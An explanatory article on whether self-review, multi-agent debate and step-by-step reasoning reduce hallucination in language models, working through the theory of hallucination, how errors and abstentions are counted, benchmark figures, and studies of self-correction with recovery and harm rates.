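# Do self-critique, debate and step-by-step reasoning reduce hallucination in language models?

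## What are these methods, and how can one tell whether they reduce hallucination?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and it generates false text as fluently as true text. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Three popular methods for reducing hallucination use only the model itself: the model reviews its own answer, several copies of the model debate the answer, or the model writes out its reasoning in steps before it answers. Whether any of them works depends partly on why models hallucinate and partly on what one counts.

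### How a model produces a false answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

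The software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and repeated answers mostly agree. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute probabilities for the next one, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer.

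In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Those birthdays contradict a known fact. Other hallucinations are claims that nothing supports. For example, a model might write that a minor Victorian engineer was fond of chess, which no record confirms or refutes. A third kind contradicts a document that the user supplied, as when a summary gives a profit of $4 million and the company's report says $3 million. Checking for this kind requires only the document, but it doesn't establish which figure is true, since the document may be wrong and the model's figure right. There may be nothing to check an unsupported claim against,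 and experiments differ in whether they count it as an error.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text that doesn't label statements as true or false. With enough data, a model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can learn one only if the training text contains it.

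They make this exact by comparing the writing of true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and split them into a valid set V and an error set E. Build a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as the sorter: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

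error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns to statements and how often such statements occur. Pretraining tends to make it small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the training text never gave the date, the sorter can do little better than chance, so its error rate is near one half and the bound on generated errors approaches 100%. A related result uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20% for birthday facts, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

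This theorem applies to pretrained models that answer, and it does not make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a lookup table and a calculator and output "I don't know" to everything else. Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, is called abstention, and the second half of their argument is about why models abstain so rarely.

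After pretraining, developers adjust the model further and measure it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Guessing a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and abstaining has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

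This half of the argument is weaker than the first because the paper shows that the common scoring rules reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

Self-critique, debate and step-by-step reasoning can't supply a fact that was never in the model's training text if the same model does all the work. The most it can do is decline to answer. But missing information doesn't cause every error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it gave 2 or 3. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a sibling model that reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the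 right answer, 1. The written steps let R1 use information it already had.

### The methods on one question

Suppose someone asks a model what year the swing bridge opened in Tolsby, an invented town. Builders started work in 1884 and the bridge opened in 1887, and the training text mentioned both years. When asked once, the model answers 1884 with probability 40%, 1887 with probability 35%, and some other year with probability 20%. It abstains the remaining 5% of the time.

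In self-critique, the model receives the question and its first answer again, with an instruction to look for mistakes. It may write that 1884 was the year work began and change its answer to 1887. It may also change a correct answer of 1887 to 1884. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no new information. If somebody adds a search result or a page from the town's records, the model has external feedback, which makes it a different task.

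Debate comes in two forms. Multi-agent debate is meant to improve a group's answer. Three copies of the model might answer a question with 1884, 1887 and 1887. Each then reads the others' answers and arguments and may revise its own, and after a few rounds they vote. Judged debate is meant to help a separate judge, either a person or another model, who could not have settled the question alone. One copy has to argue for 1884 and another for 1887, and the judge reads both cases and picks a side.

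In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked when a bridge opened, it might write that the council approved the bridge in 1883, work began a year later and construction took three years, so the bridge opened in 1887. The steps help if the model recalls them correctly. If it makes up a construction time of five years, the arithmetic is still correct, but the answer, 1889, is wrong. A reasoning model is one whose developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well).

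Self-consistency is a simpler method that samples several answers from one model and takes the most common, without any critique or debate. It is a useful comparison for debate, which also produces many answers and ends in a vote, because some of debate's benefit could come from the vote alone. Self-consistency fails in the Tolsby case. Twenty samples would yield about eight answers of 1884 and seven of 1887, and drawing more samples makes 1884 win more reliably. Voting removes the random variation in sampling and leaves the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. The spread of the samples is still informative, since a user could treat a split vote as a reason to abstain.

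### Counting errors

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It is a poor measure of hallucination because it treats a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know" alike. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Another measure is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

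These measures can give sharply conflicting results. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated by dividing those figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
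| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

Although o4-mini is two points more accurate than the other model, it gives nearly three times as many false answers. The other model's lower accuracy suggests that it holds no more facts than o4-mini. It gives fewer false answers mostly because it leaves half the questions unanswered.

A model can lower some measures of hallucination just by withholding answers. Suppose it answers all of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly. If it withholds 50 answers at random, on average 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones remain. Errors per question fall from 60% to 30%, and errors as a share of questions not answered correctly fall from 100% to 37.5%, though the model has gained no knowledge and is no better at identifying its own errors. The share of wrong answers among attempted questions stays at 60%. If the model instead withholds the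 50 answers it is least confident in, and 45 of those are wrong, 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones remain, so the share wrong among attempted questions falls to 30%. This is a real gain for the user, although it loses five right answers and adds nothing to the model's knowledge.

A method that lowers the error rate may have made the model more accurate, better at choosing when to abstain, or just more likely to abstain. To tell which happened, one needs the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after applying the method.

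A long answer, such as a page of biography, is rarely all true or all false, so evaluators split it into separate claims, check each one, and report the share that are false. A method can lower this error rate by leaving claims out, just as it can on short questions by abstaining. For example, a biography with 20 claims, three of them false, has an error rate of 15%. A revision that cuts it to eight claims, one of them false, lowers the rate to 12.5% but also reduces the number of true claims from 17 to seven. The number of true claims that remain is therefore as important as the error rate.

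### Where hallucination stands in late 2026

The choice of measure affects how one reads the best-known current figures. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted), which leaves out every question the model got right. A separate net score, from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions.

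Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy on the list, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate by the official definition is about 57%. It therefore gives a wrong answer in more than half the cases where it lacks the right one, though it gives few wrong answers overall.

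Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in the news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads this as the model hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions, which makes the model look worse than it is. The rate covers only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of them, and wrong answers make up no more than about 2.3% of the whole test.

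A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%, and the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B ranked first with 1% in an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis's benchmark. Small models can reach such rates by declining most of the questions they cannot answer. OpenAI's article illustrates the same point with a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can easily abstain, while a model that knows a little has to work out how far to trust that knowledge.

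Models have still improved a lot over the past year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that only three leading models had a net score above zero. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on its high setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. They therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 39% and 49% of all questions. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not strictly comparable with today's. That change lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement in accuracy.

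Scoring has moved slightly in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines nine evaluations into one figure, now includes this benchmark. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy on the benchmark counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

Invented references, long the most notorious kind of hallucination, have declined further. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original experiments, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented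 a reference, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the finding as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains on the fitted trend. Hallucination in niche subjects and the invention of software package names have weakened but not expired.

Readers of scientific papers may not have noticed the improvement yet. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. The number had risen sharply after the spread of language models. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result, because they tested the newest models on a fixed set of prompts, while Yin counted non-existent references that researchers had left in their manuscripts a year earlier, presumably with the help of older or cheaper models.

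Queen and Zou retested nine findings about reasoning, and five no longer held. The numbers from a 2023 experiment on self-critique or debate may likewise not apply to newer models.

### When a second pass pays

What may carry over better is the arithmetic of changing answers. Any second pass can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, follows each answer through the revision and computes two rates. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the second pass makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. With A for the initial accuracy,

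change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate applies only to the wrong answers, which make up 1 − A of the total, and the harm rate only to the right ones. With a recovery rate of 0.35 and a harm rate of 0.05, the change at an initial accuracy of 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15, a gain of 15 points. At an initial accuracy of 0.9, the same rates give 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.01, a loss of one point, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. The break-even initial accuracy is recovery / (recovery + harm), here 0.875.

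Zhang's data include a very similar case. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, first answered about 89% of the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ correctly. Its second pass corrected 122 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 35.0%) but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones (a harm rate of 5.4%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and a much higher harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because only 17% of its first answers had been right.

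The formula also applies to the other methods, if one compares answers before and after a debate, or direct answers with those reached by step-by-step reasoning. For a given recovery rate, the more accurate a model is initially, the lower the harm rate must be for a method to help. At an initial accuracy of 0.95, a method with a recovery rate of 0.35 must have a harm rate below about 1.8% to improve accuracy.

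The formula sorts answers into right and not right, so it does not capture hallucinations removed when a second pass changes a false answer to "I don't know". The change in the number of false answers is the number of right answers and abstentions that became wrong, minus the number of wrong answers that became right or became abstentions. If a review of 100 answers replaces ten false ones with abstentions and changes nothing else, accuracy stays the same, but there are ten fewer hallucinations.

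## Does asking a model to review its own answer make it more accurate?

Asking a model to review its own answer sometimes makes it more accurate, but in the largest recent test it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. The first published results looked far better, but later researchers traced much of the difference to early experimenters telling the model when it was wrong or giving it a poor first prompt.

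### The first review loops

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have one model answer a question, give feedback on its answer, and then use that feedback to improve the answer. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps for up to four rounds, stopping early if the feedback indicates that nothing needs changing. In later rounds it also receives its earlier drafts and feedback so that it can avoid repeating mistakes.

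The feedback prompt contains examples of useful criticism, which is specific about what is wrong and how to fix it. One model wrote a program that used a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. It then commented that the loop was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and rewrote the program to use the formula. Specific feedback made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote a text to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

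Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, having the model critique and revise its own answers improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. The large gains came on tasks with many acceptable outputs. In dialogue, for example, GPT-4's refined replies beat its original replies in 74.6% of comparisons. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which have one right answer each, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT gave feedback that everything looked good on 94% of these problems but had solved only 74.8% of them, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points.

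*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a grader and a memory. One component attempts the task and a second scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a third writes a short note on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes up to three such notes. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 points on household tasks in a text-based game and 20 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The method also solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while the best earlier result was 80%, by GPT-4.

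The grader used different information in each task. In the game, one version of the grader used a simple rule that triggered a new attempt when the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. In programming, the grader used tests that the model wrote for its own code. On HotpotQA, the grader compared each answer with the true one, and the model tried again only if they differed. The model never saw the true answer, but because it retried only wrong answers, it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

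### Without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop. In both tests, the model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In the first, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the oracle label, or known correct answer. In the second, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory.

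| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Review with labels | One review, no labels | Two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

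Even if a label is used only to tell a model that its answer is wrong, it reveals part of the right answer. On a five-option question, it rules out one option. If the model then guessed at random among the other four, without repeating itself, it would find the right one within two tries half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured.

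When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without labels, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have lost at least 49% of its right answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options are often loosely related to the question, so a prompt that tells the model to find problems can easily push it to another option. The GPT-4 figures are less certain than those for GPT-3.5 because they are based on 200 questions per test, and only 100 for HotpotQA. Still, HotpotQA is the test closest to hallucination because the model has to supply facts from memory, and review without labels did not improve either model's accuracy on it.

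The other diagnosis is that the first prompt was unclear. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but in the feedback step the model was asked which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that review raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues told the model at the start to include *all* the concepts, and its first attempt covered 81.8%. Adding the review then lowered coverage to 75.1% and took seven calls to the model instead of one.

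A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found both faults across the wider literature. In *Self-Refine*, for example, some of the first prompts included examples with the wrong target labels, while the revision prompts had suitable ones. The survey found no major work in which a model reliably improved a well-prompted first answer on general tasks using only its own feedback. It made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and can confirm a solution by doing the arithmetic.

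Kamoi and colleagues agreed that review works when reliable outside information is available, but they noted that some of the comparisons are unfair because the model uses a search engine only during revision, when it could also have used one for the first answer. Training a model to criticise and revise can work too, but many of the methods they surveyed needed more than 100,000 training examples.

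### How much the wording matters

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the negative results on the review prompt and the temperature setting. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with its answer, it generated the objection that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

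Temperature matters because the model's verdict on its own answer is also sampled at random. If the model gives an 80% probability to the verdict that its answer is right, it will still reject the answer one time in five at a temperature of one, but never at zero. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, raising the temperature made GPT-3.5's reviews worse but had little effect on GPT-4's. They attribute the difference to GPT-4 writing its reasons before its verdict, so that the reasons had already largely determined the verdict.

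At zero temperature, the prompts Huang and colleagues had used lowered GPT-3.5's average over six tests from 74.8% to 69.1%, and GPT-4's from 89.1% to 80.5%. Neutral prompts raised the averages of all four models in the main comparison, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, from 75.92% to 76.00%, was one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

Some of the benefit of review may have come from reasoning rather than criticism. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning, and 75.92% after a review that gave reasons before a verdict. It also scored 75.92% without any review when the first prompt asked for its reasoning.

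Despite their opposite titles, the two papers report similar results for the strongest models. Huang and colleagues also tried milder prompts at zero temperature. The mildest, which asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. Telling such models to find problems makes them substantially less accurate, while asking for a neutral check changes little. But the same mild prompt lowered Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 64% to 24%.

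### Results from newer models

In September 2026, Zhang published a test of one round of review on 29 open-weight models. The tasks were the BoolQ reading questions, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of stated correlations. Zhang did not run every model on every task, which left 82 combinations of model and task. Review lowered accuracy in 39 of them, raised it in 38 and left it unchanged in five.

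| Effect of review | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| No change | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy rose | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Many of the changes in accuracy are less than one percentage point, but some are much larger. Devstral-2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, so bad formatting may explain part of that drop.

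The biggest gains need the same caution. Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point gain on GSM8K started from an accuracy of only 17.4%. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the same model solved 81.6% of a sample of GSM8K problems without any review. A gap that wide suggests that something in Zhang's set-up, such as the prompt or a tight limit on length, held back the first answers. If so, the review repaired an artificially weak start, much as it did in the task with the missing concepts.

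On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after it reviewed its answers. Three other models all scored 84.77% on their first answers, probably because they gave the same answer to every question and it was right that often. For the review step on this task, Zhang told models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify. That instruction favours "no", so a model could have gained many points just by answering "no" more often.

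BoolQ is a cleaner test because all but one of the models started above 77.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases. Zhang also gave 11 of the models five different review instructions on BoolQ while keeping their first answers fixed. Two instructions pressed the model to keep its answer, two pressed it to switch, and a neutral one told it to change only if the passage clearly contradicted the answer. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. The more forcefully an instruction urged switching, the more right answers the models changed to wrong ones, and the extra corrections did not make up for these losses.

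Tie and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on samples of about 100 questions per test. *Self-Refine* raised average accuracy across several models by 4.7 points on HotpotQA, 1.1 on CommonSenseQA, 5.3 on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Its largest gain, 22.1 points, was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The starting accuracy there was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so poor prompting or formatting probably inflated that gain as well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, slightly more than *Self-Refine*, but lowered it on MATH by 2.5 points.

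*Reflexion* depended heavily on external tools in tests by Tie and colleagues. Its scores rose on all six tests when it had tools, but fell by 10 to 19 points on five of them when it didn't. That loss may not be robust, because in a separate cost analysis in the same paper, the version without tools gained 4.3 points on 150 MATH problems. Models trained to reason at length generally gained little from further review and took longer to answer.

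The best recent evidence for review comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Review improved results on every benchmark when the results of the five models were pooled. The gains were largest on SAT problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rose from 97% to 100% on SAT but gained less than two points on a set of mixed reasoning tasks.

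Results were different on questions that depend on expert knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% after review. It kept the right answer on only 2.5% of the questions, changed a right answer to a wrong one on 8.5%, and changed a wrong answer to the right one on 11%. The model abandoned most of its right answers, which suggests that many were guesses and that the review mainly replaced them with other guesses. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with taking the most common of several answers, so their results don't show whether review is the best use of the extra computation.

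### Choosing which answers to revise

Since review helps on some questions and harms on others, it would be better to revise only the answers likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict which ones those are. A gate uses only information available after the first answer, such as how probable the model found its own words, how long the answer is and whether it has the required format. The results varied widely:

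| Accuracy (%) | Never revise | Always revise | Revise when the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With the gate, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.2 points instead of losing 8.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate added almost nothing to the gain from revising every answer, and in the last case it eliminated the gain entirely. This is partly because identifying a doubtful answer is easier than predicting whether revising it will help. A model may have low confidence in a wrong answer and still get it wrong the second time.

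Zhang also tested a selector that chose one policy for each model and task: never revise, always revise or use the gate. In ten of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than the first answers. Training a gate requires questions with known answers, and Zhang did not test whether a gate trained on one task works on another.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the training and test questions were separate in every case. Complete paired records exist for only two of the 82 cases. In one of those, a length limit cut off about half of the model's first chains of thought, so the results do not show how it would revise a finished argument. The study includes no commercial frontier models and no models with more than 123 billion parameters.

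Zhang's results are also limited as evidence about hallucination because none of the three tasks requires a model to recall an obscure fact. All three require a definite answer, so the results do not show whether reviewing an answer makes a model more willing to abstain.

### What happens if the review is repeated

If one review lowers accuracy a little, several more might be expected to ruin it, but the arithmetic gives a milder result. Let R be the recovery rate, H the harm rate and Aₜ the accuracy after t reviews. If R and H stay the same from round to round, then

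Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − H) + (1 − Aₜ)R

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second the wrong answers that the review repairs. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, that is, when (1 − A)R = AH. Solving for A gives the limit

L = R / (R + H)

This is the break-even accuracy from the previous section. A model that starts above it loses accuracy with each review, and one that starts below it gains. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the limit by 1 − R − H, so

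Aₜ = L + (1 − R − H)ᵗ(A₀ − L)

Llama-3.1-70B spoiled more BoolQ answers than it repaired because it started above its limit, the accuracy at which a review repairs as many answers as it spoils. With a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%, that limit is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.054), or about 87%. Zhang measured a fall from 89.3% to 88.2% after one review. If these rates stayed constant, accuracy would fall to 87.5% after a second review and 87.1% after a third. Even at the limit, each further review would repair about 154 of the 3,270 answers and spoil as many.

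Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit in different notation and tested it over five rounds of review. They used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and the measured accuracies followed the predicted curves closely. In one experiment they supplied Llama-3-8B with right or wrong first answers to set its starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%. Accuracy moved towards the same final value each time. When the review prompt was "Are you sure?", the limit on GSM8K was below the model's starting accuracy, and repeated review lowered accuracy towards it.

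The formula also explains the early successes with oracle labels. If the loop stops whenever an answer is right, H is zero and the limit is 100%, however small R is. Even a model that guesses will reach the right answer given enough attempts.

The assumption of constant rates may not always hold. When Yang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only its latest answer, its rates barely changed between rounds. In general, though, the errors that survive one review are likely to be the harder ones, which would lower R in later rounds. Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo also do not fit a steady approach to a limit. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%, although with 200 questions this could be chance.

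Where the rates do hold, review can do little for a badly prompted model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%, so even endless review would leave the model well short of the 81.6% it scored on its first attempt in CorrectBench.

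## Why do models miss their own mistakes, and when do they catch them?

To correct its own answer, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. Models are better at fixing errors than at finding them, and they are less likely to flag a false statement in their own text than the same statement in a user's message. They correct themselves best when the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

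### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately how well models find mistakes and how well they correct them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to give the number of the first faulty step or answer that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 53% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5.

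A faulty step does not always lead to a wrong answer. In one chain, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of its list in the fourth step but put it back in the final answer, which was correct.

Making the models check every step separately gave them more chances to wrongly flag a sound step. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the checks are independent, it will find at least one non-existent error in a sound ten-step chain about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

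Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct wrong answers when the location of the first mistake was known. They deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model regenerate that step until it changed (up to eight times), and let it finish the chain. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%.

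These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the software restarted from the right place. The software also never gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake, so the experiment shows the benefit of retrying from the right point but provides little evidence about whether a model can act on criticism.

Restarting also made some right answers wrong. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, it corrected 44% of wrong answers and made 7% of right answers wrong. At those rates, restarting lowers overall accuracy if the initial accuracy is above about 87%. The 7% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 45 right answers.

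In simulations, the recovery rate exceeded the harm rate on most tasks once the error-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was right less often than that. These models date from 2023, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that newer ones also struggled to find the first mistake in a worked maths solution, even when given the correct solution. Lacking the answer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

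### Errors in a model's own text

GPT-4 was checking PaLM 2's work in that experiment, not its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat the same error in their own text and in someone else's. In one version, the user's message asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer was 3. In the other, the user asked only the question, and Tsui placed the false answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue from there. The blind spot is then

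1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

The table gives averages for 14 open-weight models that were not reasoning models or had their reasoning mode switched off.

| Planted errors corrected (%) | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
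| Harder mathematics (from MATH) | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

For school arithmetic, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Tsui's average across all models and tests was 64.5%, which means that models corrected errors in their own text about a third as often as they corrected the same errors in a user's message.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. In ordinary writing, "Wait" usually comes before a second thought, so it makes a correction more likely even though it adds no information about the question. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

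Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so the experiment does not show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. That risk is real, since Yang and colleagues found that repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" lowered a model's accuracy on arithmetic. Some of the blind spot may also come from stopping too early. Several models often added nothing after the planted error, perhaps because "The answer is 3" already looks like a complete reply.

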